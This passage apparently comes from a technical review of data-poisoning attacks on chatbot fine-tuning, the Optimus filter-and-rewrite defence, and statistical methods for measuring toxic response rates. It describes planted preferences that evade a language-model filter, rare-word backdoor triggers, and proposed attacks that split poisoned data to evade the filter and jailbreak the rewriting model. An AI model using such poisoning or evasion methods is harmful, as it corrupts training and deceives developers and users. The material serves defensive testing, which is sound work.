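A language model can also fail as a filter when the data contains no jailbreak text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a fondness for a person, country or religion in a dataset of short, ordinary answers. They used GPT-5.1-mini as a filter and gave it a full description of the attack and its target, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kind of filter had caught every poisoned example in several standard attacks.

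Having another model paraphrase every answer in the training data didn't reliably help. It cut the share of test questions in which GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as its favourite from 78% to 24%, but raised the share for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. Models trained on clean data hardly ever gave these answers.

Such an attack may be harder to use for toxicity. In their main experiments, Draganov and colleagues poisoned the whole dataset, and they planted a preference rather than abuse. Optimus also does more than paraphrase a flagged reply. It discards the reply and writes a new one from the context, so none of the attacker's wording in the reply survives. But this protects only the pairs that the filter flags, and most of the *Phantom Transfer* examples would have passed as harmless.

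### Attacks that nobody has tried on Optimus

Cheruvu and colleagues attacked the filter and the writer separately. An attacker who knows the whole defence would want to attack both, but a single pair can't do this, because it must get past the filter to stay in the data unchanged, and the writer only replaces pairs that the filter flags. The attacker could instead split the poisoned pairs, putting a filter-evading suffix on some and jailbreak text for the writer on the rest. The chatbot would then learn from many toxic pairs that the filter missed, with fewer honest comparisons left to correct it. How high the RTR would go is unknown, and 17.3% is the natural starting point for guesses.

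The attacks also did not target the final RTR directly. The optimised suffix was designed to make the filter answer "yes", and the generated ones to make individual replacements as toxic as possible. Both are proxies for the attacker's goal, and the first was a poor one, since a 52.23% fall in recall moved the RTR by less than 5 points. An attacker with the defender's code could build several poisoned datasets, run each through a private copy of Optimus, and plant the one that produces the most toxic chatbot. At about 4.1 hours a run, 20 attempts would take three and a half days. An end-to-end search like this might show, for example, that evasion is more effective when concentrated on toxicity agreement.

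Both kinds of attack would also be a fair test of any extra protection. Cheruvu and colleagues suggest adding an existing jailbreak detector in front of Optimus. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains a model to delete injected instructions from data before another model processes it. The injected instructions in its training examples are taken from other samples in a public dataset and look quite unlike an optimised string of odd tokens. An evaluator who adds either component should give the attacker access to it and run the attacks again, because the added component also processes text that the attacker wrote.

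## Measuring the toxic response rate

The RTR of a chatbot depends on the contexts in the test set, the settings used to generate the replies, and the classifier that scores them. Two testers who make these choices differently can get very different figures for the same chatbot.

### Where the test contexts come from

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si and colleagues (2022) sent forum comments to a 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot and scored the replies with Perspective API. The chatbot gave toxic replies to 8.4% of comments from 4chan's politics board, but only 1.0% of those from a Reddit forum about films.

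The same experiment shows why testers should report clean and toxic contexts separately. The chatbot gave toxic replies to 11.3% of the toxic 4chan comments and 7.3% of the harmless ones. Harmless comments with toxic replies still made up a larger share of all exchanges than toxic comments with toxic replies (5.21% against 3.17%), but only because 72% of the comments were harmless.

Cheruvu and colleagues took their toxic test contexts from the same datasets as the planted pairs. This makes the test sensitive to the attack, but it doesn't show how the chatbot responds to other kinds of provocation. For the specialised category they had only 300 test examples, so they reached 1,000 contexts by adding examples from the validation set and unused training examples. Some of these contexts probably also helped to tune the evaluation classifier. The overlap may not matter much, because the classifier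 scores the chatbot's new replies, not those in the dataset.

### Searching for contexts that produce toxic replies

A fixed test set makes comparisons fair because every model gets the same contexts, but it can only reveal problems that those contexts provoke. The alternative is to search for contexts that make a particular chatbot give toxic responses.

Si and colleagues built ToxicBuddy, an early search tool. They collected harmless comments that had drawn toxic replies from one chatbot, fine-tuned GPT-2 on them, and had it write 3,000 new queries in the same style. When sent to the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, 10.57% of the queries from the best version were harmless and drew a toxic reply, compared with 0.71% for a fixed set of safe messages.

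The rate on a fixed set of offensive messages was only 1.00%. Comparing this with the rate for the searched queries is unfair because the measure counts only toxic replies to harmless queries, which excludes most of the offensive messages. However, a second classifier, which scored replies regardless of the query, gave rates of 9.43% for the searched queries and 1.00% for the offensive messages, so the search did find weaknesses that ordinary insults missed.

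A toxic reply may also depend on a whole conversation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, sent chatbots five ToxicBuddy queries in a row, each of which had failed individually, and some of these conversations ended in a toxic reply. They then fine-tuned a chatbot, ToxicChat, on conversations that grow steadily more toxic, and had it talk to three target chatbots over several turns. It drew toxic replies at rates of 34% to 67%, or 10% to 12% when they counted only replies to harmless messages. A check on single messages would have passed 82% of the harmless messages that drew toxic replies.

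The tests of Optimus and the older defences score one reply to each ready-made context, so they can't detect this kind of escalation. A low rate per reply can also add up to a much higher rate per conversation. If a chatbot gives toxic replies to 3.2% of toxic contexts, a user who stays hostile for ten turns has about a 28% chance of getting at least one toxic reply, assuming the turns are independent. If one toxic reply makes the next more likely, the expected number of toxic replies is higher.

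ToxicBuddy and ToxicChat attacked chatbots that are now old and small, so their success rates don't indicate how current models would perform. Testers should still run a new search for bad contexts on each chatbot. ToxicBuddy's basic version drew toxic replies to harmless queries 23.47% of the time on the chatbot that had supplied its training examples, but only 3.27% to 8.27% of the time on three others. If a tester reuses contexts found on the undefended chatbot to test the defended one, the defence may look better than it is.

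Unlike a fixed set, searched contexts show how toxic a chatbot can become when someone looks for its weaknesses, and the result depends on how hard the tester looked. Searched contexts also tend to resemble one another, so 3,000 of them cover a narrower range of inputs than 3,000 independent messages.

### Unknown triggers

A tester who plants a backdoor knows its trigger and can insert it into the test contexts. A developer checking a chatbot for somebody else's backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, and testing on a fixed set of clean contexts will almost certainly miss the backdoor.

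Weeks and colleagues chose their triggers from the rarest complete English words in PersonaChat, such as "manifesto". If one of these words occurs once among the dataset's 162,064 utterances, a random sample of 1,000 three-turn contexts has about a 2% chance of containing it. Even if the sample does contain it, a backdoor that always works would raise the RTR by only 0.1 percentage points.

A search like ToxicBuddy probably wouldn't help either. It needs some successful queries to learn from, and words that are merely similar to the trigger may have no effect.

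A developer who has the training data can test its rare words as possible triggers. Inserting each of 5,000 candidate words into 20 clean contexts requires generating 100,000 replies, which is feasible for a small chatbot. A backdoor that works 70% of the time would produce about 14 toxic replies out of 20 for the trigger word. This method would miss a trigger that is a topic or a combination of words.

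### Jailbreak prompts typed to the finished chatbot

Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot easier to manipulate with prompts. Cheruvu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title states that fine-tuning aligned models compromises their safety "even when users do not intend to". Deliberate poisoning can do more damage, as it did to the undefended Llama-3-8B in the *Data to Defense* experiments.

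Optimus is designed only to remove toxicity learned from the fine-tuning data, and Cheruvu and colleagues explicitly leave preserving the base model's safety training to future work. Neither they nor Weeks and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts on the finished chatbots. A low RTR therefore doesn't show that a defended chatbot would refuse a harmful request or withstand a jailbreak.

A tester could run the same jailbreak prompts on the base model and on the chatbots from all four comparison runs. The difference between the base model and the chatbot fine-tuned on harmless data measures the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Any further change in the attacked chatbots is due to the planted data. The jailbreak results need their own success rate, because a toxicity classifier may miss dangerous instructions given in a polite tone. If the prompts are optimised, the tester should optimise them again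 for each chatbot, just as a search needs repeating.

### How the chatbot samples its replies

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine which one it uses. The most important setting is the temperature T. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature can either hide toxicity or exaggerate it, because it favours the tokens that were already most likely. Suppose that at T = 1 the next word has a 98% chance of being civil and a 2% chance of being an insult. The chance of an insult falls to 1.3% at T = 0.9 and to 0.04% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would never produce the insult, but it would produce it every time if the insult's probability were 60%.

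Cheruvu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9. Si and colleagues used beam search, which compares several possible replies and returns the most probable one, so the same context always gets the same reply. Because of this difference, their toxicity rates would not be comparable even if they had tested the same chatbot on the same contexts. A tester should use the settings that real users will get. If users can change the temperature, the tester should measure the RTR at more than one value.

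One reply per context is enough to estimate the average RTR, but not to show how toxic replies are distributed across contexts. For example, two chatbots could both have an RTR of 1%, where one has a 1% chance of giving a toxic reply to any context and the other always gives a toxic reply to 10 of the 1,000 contexts and never to the rest. With one reply per context, they would look the same. With 25 replies per context, about 22% of contexts would get at least one toxic reply from the first chatbot, compared with 1% for the second. The second pattern suggests a specific cause that the developer can look for, such as a topic or phrase that the attacker targeted.

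A limit on reply length can also hide toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues stopped replies at 128 tokens, which is probably enough for small talk but would cut off a longer answer before it turned toxic. The classifier may have a limit too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A 128-token reply in English can be slightly longer than that.

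### What the evaluation classifier misses

Both groups trained versions of BERT as their evaluation classifiers. Weeks and colleagues trained theirs on individual Wikipedia comments, so the training data has no examples of toxicity that depends on earlier turns. Cheruvu and colleagues trained one classifier for each category of toxicity, using context-response pairs from the same sources as the attack data.

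| Evaluation classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks and colleagues, plain attacks | 95.8% | 65.9% |
| Weeks and colleagues, reworded attacks | 95% | 73% |
| Cheruvu and colleagues, offensive data | 91.27% | 59.93% |
| Cheruvu and colleagues, specialised data | 86.06% | 59.67% |

Cheruvu and colleagues also print the last precision figure as 80.06%, probably a typo for 86.06%. They report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.81% over toxic and harmless examples. Given the number of examples of each kind in their validation set, a precision of 86.06% gives that score almost exactly, while 80.06% gives about 80.4%.

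The low recall is deliberate. A classifier scores each reply and flags those above a threshold, and both groups raised the threshold to avoid flagging harmless replies. This also makes the classifier miss more toxic ones. On the offensive validation data, it missed about two in five.

This was a cautious choice for Weeks and colleagues, because understating toxicity made their attacks look weaker. Cheruvu and colleagues followed the same practice to test a defence, which looks stronger when toxicity is understated. Their evaluation classifier also caught only about 60% of the toxic pairs, while the filter it was helping to test caught more than 80% in both categories.

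### Correcting the observed rate

If a tester knows the classifier's error rates, they can estimate the true rate of toxic replies. The classifier flags some of the toxic replies, according to its recall, and some of the harmless ones, according to its false positive rate:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

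The next table applies this formula to three RTRs for LLaMA-2-Chat on the offensive data, using a recall of 59.93%. Cheruvu and colleagues don't give the classifier's false positive rate, but their precision, recall and validation set sizes imply that it is about 1.4%.

| Condition | Observed RTR | Corrected, no false positives | Corrected, 1% false positives | Corrected, 1.4% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
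| Attack, no defence | 50.8% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| No attack | 8.8% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Attack, Optimus with canned replies | 0.2% | 0.3% | −1.4% | −2.1% |

A negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. With a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 10 of every 1,000 harmless replies, but here it flagged only about 2 replies in total. Its false positive rate on these replies must be much lower than on the validation data. This is plausible if the defended chatbot often repeats the canned reply, since the classifier gives similar scores to copies in similar contexts.

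The correction can also give a result above 100%. On the specialised data, the undefended BART chatbot had an RTR of 79.8%. Dividing this by the validation recall of 59.67% gives a corrected rate of 134%. In one of the backdoor tests by Weeks and colleagues, an observed rate of 99.50% and a recall of 65.9% give 151%. The classifiers' recall must have been much higher on these chatbots' replies than on the validation sets. Poisoned chatbots probably produce typical abuse that resembles the classifier's training data or text the classifier helped select.

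Using the right recall matters even when the corrected rate does not exceed 100%. For the indiscriminate attack on DD-BART, the observed RTR was 60.52% on toxic contexts. Correcting it with the classifier's 65.9% recall on the Wikipedia comments gives 91.8%, while using its 96.67% recall on the planted messages gives 62.6%.

The evaluation classifier's recall could be lower on a defended chatbot's replies than on the validation data. The chatbot's remaining toxic replies may come mostly from training examples that were too subtle for the filter to catch, and the classifier may miss such replies too. If its recall were 20%, an observed RTR of 0.2% would mean a true rate of 1%, and if its recall were 5%, the true rate would be 4%. A classifier that detects blatant abuse from the undefended chatbot but misses subtle abuse from the defended one will exaggerate the effect of the defence.

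Cheruvu and colleagues also retrained their evaluation classifiers with contextual healing replies, to cover the kind of text that defended chatbots produce. Precision and recall on the validation data hardly changed. The retraining should reduce false positives on kind, harmless replies, but the classifiers may also have learned to treat that style as safe, which could make them more likely to miss a sympathetic reply that ignores a hint of self-harm. This risk is especially important for the attack that makes Optimus's writer produce toxic replacements, because those replacements may be written in a similar style.

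### Using the same classifier as filter and judge

Measuring the RTR with the filter's own classifier is circular. Suppose the classifier recognises insults but not threats. The filter removes the insults from the training data but leaves the threats, and the chatbot learns to make them. The classifier then misses the threats in the chatbot's replies, so the measured RTR is zero however often the chatbot makes threats.

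In their plain attacks, Weeks and colleagues used their own classifier both as the training-time filter and to compute the RTR, which was 5.86% for DD-BART on toxic contexts. When they used Perspective as the filter and kept the same evaluation classifier, the RTR was 10.86%. We can't tell from these figures whether their own classifier was the better filter or missed the same kind of toxicity in both filtering and evaluation.

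In the reworded attacks, the evaluation classifier had extra training on reworded abuse, so it was no longer identical to the paper's own filter. The two filters' ranking reversed, with an RTR of 36.72% for the paper's filter and 31.00% for Perspective. The rewording may simply have transferred better to the paper's filter, but the reversal is also consistent with the shared classifier having made that filter look better in the plain test.

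The multi-level filter is even more circular, because the evaluation classifier then mostly scores replies that an identical classifier has already approved.

The problem extends beyond these experiments. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. When the same tool is used for both, models get good scores for avoiding whatever it flags, including harmless text.

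Cheruvu and colleagues avoided the direct form of this problem, since Optimus's filter and their evaluation classifiers are different models with different training. The filter and the classifiers could still miss the same toxic replies. A tester can measure how much two classifiers overlap by running both on the same human-labelled toxic replies and checking whether the second catches what the first misses.

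### Perspective API and moderation models

New projects can no longer rely on Perspective API, long the standard way to measure toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests after February and will close the service on 31 December 2026.

Its scores were already hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on a public benchmark. A tester who compares a new RTR with an old one could therefore mistake an update to the classifier for an improvement in the chatbot.

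Perspective also scores text without the conversation around it, so it can't recognise a reply that is toxic only in context. Si and colleagues had three of their team label 950 sentences and found 92.9% pairwise agreement with Perspective's scores. This figure may overstate how well Perspective detects toxicity, because if most of the sentences were harmless, a classifier that flagged nothing would also have agreed with people most of the time.

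Moderation models such as OpenAI's have a similar balance of errors. On the offensive pairs, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 0.48% of the harmless examples and Perspective wrongly flagged 0.39%. Such low rates are valuable when toxicity is rare, but both services missed almost half of the toxic examples. With a downloadable classifier, a developer can at least keep a fixed copy and score old and new chatbots in the same way.

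### Language models as judges

Many testers now use a language model to judge whether replies are toxic. The model can take the whole conversation into account and apply a detailed definition of toxicity, but recent checks against human labels show large errors, both in missing toxic replies and in flagging harmless ones.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 replies to harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three small general-purpose language models flagged 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8%. The classifier's published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. That may be tolerable when nearly half of the replies are harmful, as they were here, but at the same error rate, a chatbot that never gave a harmful reply would have a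 measured toxic response rate of about 16%.

A judge's errors can raise or lower the measured toxic response rate, depending on the chatbot, but researchers sometimes treat them as always pushing it one way. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that human experts disagreed with its judge on 36 of 270 answers. The judge had missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, so the paper presents its attack success rates as lower bounds. But the reported error rates of 9.6% and 3.7% are shares of all 270 answers. The published precision implies that only about 76 answers were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged roughly 13% of those. On a chatbot that rarely misbehaved, the same judge would overstate the toxic response rate.

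In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because of their topic. The paper calls its attack success rates upper bounds.

The next table applies these error rates to a chatbot whose true rate of toxic replies is 5%. Some of the false positive rates are calculated from the published counts. The judges were tested on different material, so the table isn't a ranking.

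| Judge and test | Recall | False positive rate | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, offensive pairs | 52.1% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| BERT classifier of Cheruvu and colleagues, offensive pairs | 59.9% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Optimus's filter, offensive pairs | 85.8% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Small language model (Qwen2.5-7B), *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 17.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Trained classifier, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 97.4% | 15.9% | 20.0% |
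| Language model judge, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 13% | 17% |
| Language model judge, *SARSteer* | 98.4% | 13.7% | 17.9% |

When toxicity is rare, a judge's false positive rate affects the measured toxic response rate more than its recall does. The judge from *SARSteer* catches almost every unsafe reply, but its false positives would make the measured rate more than three times the true rate.

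Larger models also make mistakes as judges. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, the judges Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. A third judge, Fanar, missed between 5 and 20 violations for every false alarm, depending on the prompt. Another judge often refused to rate answers, especially bad ones, because of its safety filter. If a tester drops such refusals, the RTR falls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are toxic and the judge refuses to rate 40 of the toxic ones. Dropping those 40 gives an RTR of 60/960, or 6.25%, instead of 10%. The tester should count refusals separately and have a person read those replies.

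*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. They may have similar trouble with risk ignorance, where a reply contains nothing offensive but is harmful because of what it overlooks.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the same weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, panels of judges were almost unanimous on some kinds of behaviour and still contradicted the human labels.

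### Checking the result by hand

The safest approach is to measure the classifier's errors on replies from the chatbot under test. The tester has people read the flagged replies and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and then calculates

true rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the observed RTR, and a and b are the shares of flagged and unflagged replies that people judge toxic. This doesn't assume that recall on a validation set carries over.

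Suppose the classifier flags 2 of a defended chatbot's 1,000 replies, an RTR of 0.2%, and people agree that both are toxic. They then read 200 of the other 998 replies and find one more toxic reply, which suggests that about 0.5% of the unflagged replies are toxic. The estimated true rate is therefore about 0.7%, more than three times the RTR. An estimate based on one toxic reply in 200 has a wide margin of error, so a real check would need a larger sample.

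The tester should repeat this for the undefended attack and the no-attack baseline, because the classifier may make different errors on each. The readers need to see the earlier turns but shouldn't know which chatbot wrote a reply or how the classifier labelled it. The labellers for *SARSteer* worked under these blind conditions.

Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At least two people should therefore label each reply, and the tester should publish how often they disagreed. When the RTR is near zero, a disagreement over two or three replies can change the result as much as the choice of defence.

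## Deciding what counts as a near-zero rate

Weeks and colleagues call any RTR above zero a problem for real-world deployment. Cheruvu and colleagues count a defence as successful if it brings the RTR close to or below the no-attack baseline. That baseline is 13.1% for LLaMA-2-Chat on the specialised data, so a defence that leaves the chatbot giving 130 toxic replies per 1,000 toxic contexts would count as successful for Cheruvu and colleagues, but Weeks and colleagues would still call that rate a problem.

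### Three claims behind "near-zero"

The strongest claim of a near-zero rate is that the tester observed no toxic replies. Cheruvu and colleagues report an RTR of 0 for BART after replacing the flagged responses. They averaged the rates of three trained models, each tested on 1,000 toxic contexts, and rounded to one decimal place, so there could still have been one toxic reply in 3,000.

A weaker claim is that the rate is close to zero. Cheruvu and colleagues describe Optimus's results against reworded attacks in dialog-based learning as "nearly 0" without stating the highest rate that would qualify. The rates were 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.64%, so the largest is 32 times the smallest.

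The weakest claim is that the rate is no higher than the no-attack baseline. This standard suits a defence that is only meant to remove toxicity learned from the fine-tuning data. It is a poor test of whether the chatbot is fit for release, because a user who receives an insult doesn't care whether the chatbot learned it from an attacker or from its original training.

The baseline also has a margin of error. Even when each rate is measured on 3,000 replies, two chatbots with the same true rate of 13% can easily have measured rates 1.7 points apart by chance. In the recall stress test, an RTR of 12.9% met the 13.1% target and 13.6% missed it, but the difference between these results is too small to rule out chance.

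### What zero toxic replies can show

Suppose a chatbot has a true toxic response rate of p, and its replies are independent. The chance that n replies include no toxic ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n = 1,000 replies finds no toxic ones, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would find a toxic reply. The limit is close to 3/n for any large test because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

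| Replies, none of them toxic | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 274 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

No finite test can show that the rate is exactly zero, so a developer needs a threshold above zero, ideally chosen before the test. One way to choose it is to start from expected use. If a chatbot will receive 100,000 toxic messages a month and its owner will tolerate ten toxic replies to them, the threshold is 0.01%. To support that threshold, a test would need about 30,000 replies, none of them toxic.

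Such a test is strict. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still give at least one toxic reply in about a quarter of tests of that size. A developer who wants the test to allow a few toxic replies needs a larger sample.

### The counts behind 0.02% and 0.64%

Cheruvu and colleagues averaged their dialog-based learning results over five trials. If they used the same test sizes as Weeks and colleagues, 1,000 contexts of each type per trial, each rate comes from 5,000 replies. The published rates are consistent with this, since all are multiples of 0.02%, or one reply in 5,000. The intervals below use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

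| Contexts | RTR with Optimus | Toxic replies in 5,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attack, clean | 0.02% | 1 | 0.0005% to 0.11% |
| Backdoor attack, trigger | 0.04% | 2 | 0.005% to 0.14% |
| Indiscriminate attack, clean | 0.02% | 1 | 0.0005% to 0.11% |
| Indiscriminate attack, toxic | 0.64% | 32 | 0.44% to 0.90% |

One toxic reply in 5,000 is an observed rate of 0.02%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is more than five times that. If the true rate were at that upper end, 5,000 replies would include one or no toxic replies only 2.5% of the time. The 0.02% is therefore best read as "probably below about 0.1%".

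None of the four rates meets the strictest claim, because each test produced at least one toxic reply. It is harder to determine whether they meet the baseline, because Cheruvu and colleagues do not report a result without an attack for this experiment. Weeks and colleagues measured a rate of 0.64% on toxic contexts for DD-BART trained on harmless conversations, the same as the rate with Optimus. The match is encouraging, but the two groups may have scored the replies with different classifiers, and chance could hide a difference of 0.3 percentage points in either direction.

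On clean contexts, the no-attack rate was 0, so Optimus's 0.02% is technically above the baseline. But a difference of one reply in 5,000 is no evidence that the attack had any effect, so a baseline comparison needs a stated margin.

### Why five trained models are a small sample

The 5,000 replies came from five separately trained chatbots, but these intervals pool them as if they came from one. If some training runs produce a more toxic chatbot than others, the intervals are too narrow.

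With k trained models and m replies from each, the variance of the average rate is approximately

τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the models' true rates. The pooled interval includes only the second term. Collecting more replies from the same models shrinks that term, but only more training runs can reduce τ²/k.

The results from Weeks and colleagues show how large the omitted term can be. All three rows of the table are averages over five models.

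| Test | RTR | Spread expected from sampling replies | Observed spread | Pooled interval | Interval from the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, no attack, toxic contexts | 0.64% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44% to 0.90% | 0.38% to 0.90% |
| BlenderBot, TBot-S backdoor, 1% injected | 7.44% | 0.83 | 11.11 | 6.7% to 8.2% | 0% to 23% |
| BlenderBot, TBot-S backdoor, 10% injected | 70.58% | 1.44 | 14.81 | 69% to 72% | 50% to 91% |

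The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column treats each model's rate as one observation and is only approximate, especially for the 1% attack, where the formula gives a negative lower limit.

Pooling did no harm for the unattacked chatbots, which varied no more than chance would predict, but it was badly misleading for the backdoors, which worked much better on some models than on others. At an injection rate of 30%, the spread fell to 0.37 points because the backdoor worked on nearly every trigger context in all five models. The models therefore varied most when there was just enough poison for the attack to work some of the time. A defence that catches most of the planted pairs may leave a chatbot in that range.

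Cheruvu and colleagues publish only the averages for Optimus. The 32 toxic replies could be spread evenly, with six or seven from each model, or all come from one model with an RTR of 3.2%. The difference matters because a developer releases one model.

The earlier formula for zero toxic replies also applies to whole training runs. If five runs all produce an acceptable chatbot, up to 45% of future runs could still produce an unacceptable one, at 95% confidence. With three runs, the limit is 63%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 successful runs, or about ten days of computing at the 4.1 hours per run that Optimus took for LLaMA-2-Chat.

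### From a rate to a user's exposure

The chance of at least one toxic reply in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 replies to toxic contexts:

| Toxic response rate | Chance of at least one toxic reply in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.02%, observed with Optimus on clean and trigger-free contexts | 2% |
| 0.11%, the upper end of its interval | 10% |
| 0.64%, observed with Optimus on toxic contexts | 47% |
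| 0.90%, the upper end of its interval | 60% |
| 13.1%, the specialised no-attack baseline | Almost 100% |

The first two rows show what those rates would mean if they held for toxic contexts. At the baseline rate of 13.1%, even ten toxic contexts would give a 75% chance of at least one toxic reply.

This calculation assumes that every context is equally risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for contexts with different probabilities pᵢ:

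1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that 99 of 100 contexts never produce a toxic reply and the remaining one does so 64% of the time. The average is still 0.64%. But someone who never sends that one context has no risk, while someone who sends all 100 has a 64% chance of a toxic reply, compared with 47% if every context had the average rate.

### What the average hides

A user's exposure also depends on what they talk about. Optimus's full pipeline with the two commercial filters gave LLaMA-2-Chat the following RTRs on the specialised data.

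| Filter and replacement replies | All contexts | Biased opinion | Toxicity agreement | Risk ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, canned | 6.8% | 1.51% | 5.92% | 13.75% |
| OpenAI, contextual | 9.7% | 1.74% | 8.20% | 20.44% |
| Perspective, canned | 8.2% | 5.34% | 2.43% | 20.56% |
| Perspective, contextual | 7.7% | 4.18% | 2.96% | 18.98% |

Every rate for risk ignorance is above the 13.1% baseline, even though every total is below it. With Perspective and canned replies, a person who mentions their distress ten times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one reply that misses it, if the replies are independent. The same calculation with the overall rate of 8.2% gives 58%.

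The comparison with 13.1% is rough because Cheruvu and colleagues don't give separate baselines for the sub-categories. The base model may already have been poor at noticing distress. To tell how much of the problem came from the attack, a tester needs the no-attack rate for risk ignorance alone.

Separate rates for each kind of toxicity also rest on fewer contexts. The published percentages fit a test set with only 274 contexts for risk ignorance. Even if a chatbot gave no toxic replies to those, its true rate could be as high as 1.1%. A test of 1,000 contexts can therefore support a limit of 0.3% overall, but not for each kind of toxicity.

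### Forecasting replies too rare to observe

Some toxic replies may be too rare to appear in a test of any practical size, but a developer can estimate how likely each query is to produce one. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this for a modest set of queries, then extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger set.

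The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that among 1,000 contexts, the worst 1% each produce a toxic reply at least 1% of the time, and the single worst does so 5% of the time. If p is the probability of a toxic reply, −log p falls from 4.61 at the one-in-100 level to 3.00 at the one-in-1,000 level, which multiplies it by 0.65. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies −log p by the same factor. The worst of 10,000 contexts would then produce a toxic reply about 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 28%.

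Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a tester can compute directly from the model's token probabilities. Toxic replies have no fixed wording, so a tester would have to sample many replies to each context.

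The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. A backdoor breaks these assumptions, because extrapolating from ordinary contexts would not predict what the trigger does.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) focus on rare replies to a single query. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply to each. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

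Errors by the judge could account for part of the jump. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies on average, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one when a request gets 10,000 harmless replies.

Since 10,000 replies per query is expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, sample k replies xᵢ to a query c from this version, and reweight them:

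estimated rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the reply under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe model. Suppose the unsafe model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the original. In 500 samples, about 100 are harmful and each counts as p/q, or 0.001, so the estimated rate is 0.1/500, or 0.02%. Ordinary sampling would need 5,000 replies to find one harmful reply on average. In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

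The method requires the model's weights, which a developer testing a fine-tuned chatbot usually has. The developer may also already have an unsafe version, since the comparison runs include the same base model trained on the poisoned data without a defence. Angell and colleagues mention fine-tuning as another way to build the unsafe model, but their experiments use the activation method. Using a poisoned chatbot instead would therefore require a separate check against ordinary sampling.

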